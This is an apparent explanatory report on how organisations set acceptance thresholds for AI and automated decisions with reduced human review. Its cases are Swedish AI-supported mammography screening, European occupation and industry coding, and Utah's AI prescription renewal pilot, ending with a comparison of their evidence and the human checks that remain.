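*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of readings fell by 44%. The full results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its condition because the upper end of that interval was below 20%. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

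Sensitivity rose significantly, to 80.5% in the AI group. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 / (338 + 82). Most of the increase came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, which means they had not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never cause harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

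Lång and colleagues also break down the first 39,996 women in the AI group by risk score.

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |
| No score | 306 | Two | 0 | 0 |

The second reader concentrated on the 7% of women who had 85% of the detected cancers. That 85% alone is not enough evidence that a single reading was safe for the rest, because the table leaves out cancers that the one reader missed. The trial needed at least two years of follow-up to count the missed cancers that appeared later.

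Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers but not in situ ones. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read, was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. However, the 20% limit applied to all women together, and the researchers sized the trial for that comparison. They did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether results differed between those groups.

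The radiologists could see the risk scores. The researchers hoped this would make them more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on the others, but they warn that it could lead to automation bias over time. The trial used only one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one version of Transpara. The researchers are keeping the images to test later versions against the known outcomes.

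Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, AI reduced radiologists' workload by 33.5%, and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings.

### Occupation and industry codes in Europe

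European statistical offices have published some of their thresholds. In the UK, the ONS Data Science Campus' *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)* describes a prototype with a target of 95% accuracy on the answers it coded automatically. For census occupations, a probability threshold of 0.6 met the target, with 73% of answers coded automatically. For census industries, automatic codes were only 92% accurate.

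The team then tried the method on three other surveys, with a separate threshold for each occupation.

| Survey | Coded automatically | Accuracy of automatic codes |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 infections | 66% | 90% |
| Hours and earnings | 67% | 87% |
| Graduates' destinations | 48% | 81% |

All three missed the target. The team suggests that this may be because it had trained the model on different surveys.

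The model was also more accurate than the office's older tool overall but less accurate on one occupation group. Without any threshold, it coded 75.9% of jobs in the infection survey correctly, compared with 45.7% for the older tool. For book-keepers and payroll managers, it coded only 52.2% correctly, compared with 70.1% for the older tool. If the office had replaced the older tool because of the overall figures, it would have coded fewer of these jobs correctly.

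France's statistics office, INSEE, set overall accuracy goals that a new system had to meet before it could code occupations in the census. *Machine learning for coding occupations in the Census* (Malherbe, Coudin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set-up like the claims firm's. Two people labelled each of about 100,000 answers, and a third decided when they disagreed. The new system met the overall goals and did at least as well as the old one on people's current occupations. It did worse on the previous occupations of retired and unemployed people, more of whom had answered on paper. Sending some answers to human coders improved accuracy by a few points.

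AIML4OS, a European project on machine learning in official statistics, based its threshold for accepting automatic codes on human performance. Its program compares each answer with text that already has a code and accepts matches that score at least 0.91. This keeps errors below 3–4%, about the same as for manual coding. With codes from a neural network included, the project could automatically code 38% of occupations but only 13% of industries.

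Here too, accuracy depended on the source of the answers. The program's five best guesses included the right occupation for 95% of answers in an earnings survey that professional staff fill in, but for only 76% in the labour force survey, which members of the public answer in their own words.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In early 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to start renewing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The system can't change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

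Review falls in three phases over 12 months. According to Healthesystems, doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every decision afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that review then drops to 10%.

Accounts differ on what the number 250 refers to. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives it as 250 patients, but Fortune and *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) describe 250 renewals for each class of medicine. The pilot covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would provide only one or two cases per drug on average. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals of blood pressure drugs, the lower confidence bound on accuracy for that class would be 98.8%. Under either reading, the number is an acceptance criterion only if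 it comes with a limit on errors.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it. It argues that every refill needs a clinical reassessment because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. On this view, a renewal that exactly matches the old prescription can still be wrong, so the pilot's results will depend on what its reviewers count as an error.

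### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the organisation measured | How it divided the cases | What people still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US injury reports | Agreement with experts' codes | By field and confidence | Codes below the threshold |
| Swedish breast screening | Cancers found, interval cancers and false alarms | By risk score | Every examination, with two readers for the highest scores |
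| French census | Agreement with codes from two people | Current and previous occupation | Some of the answers |
| Utah prescriptions | Doctors' reviews of early renewals | By type of drug | Uncertain cases and a 10% share |

The Swedish trial is the strongest evidence because it compared reduced review with full review over the same period and followed the women afterwards. But it reduced the number of readers from two to one, so it can't show what would happen if no radiologist looked at the low-risk images. The US bureau went further and accepted most codes without a person choosing them, but a single error in its work does much less harm.

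In both the Swedish trial and the French census, the main conditions applied to all cases combined. The French result shows the risk, because the system met its overall goals despite doing worse than its predecessor on previous occupations. The claims firm's rule, which sets a separate minimum for each segment, would have kept those answers with human coders, at least if the coders were more accurate than the system.

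The examples also differ in how easily the organisation could restore its earlier level of review. The US bureau still had people coding the difficult reports, so it could give them the COVID cases as well. A Swedish screening programme that had reduced its radiologists' hours in line with the trial would need 79% more readings to return to double reading, in a specialty already short of staff.
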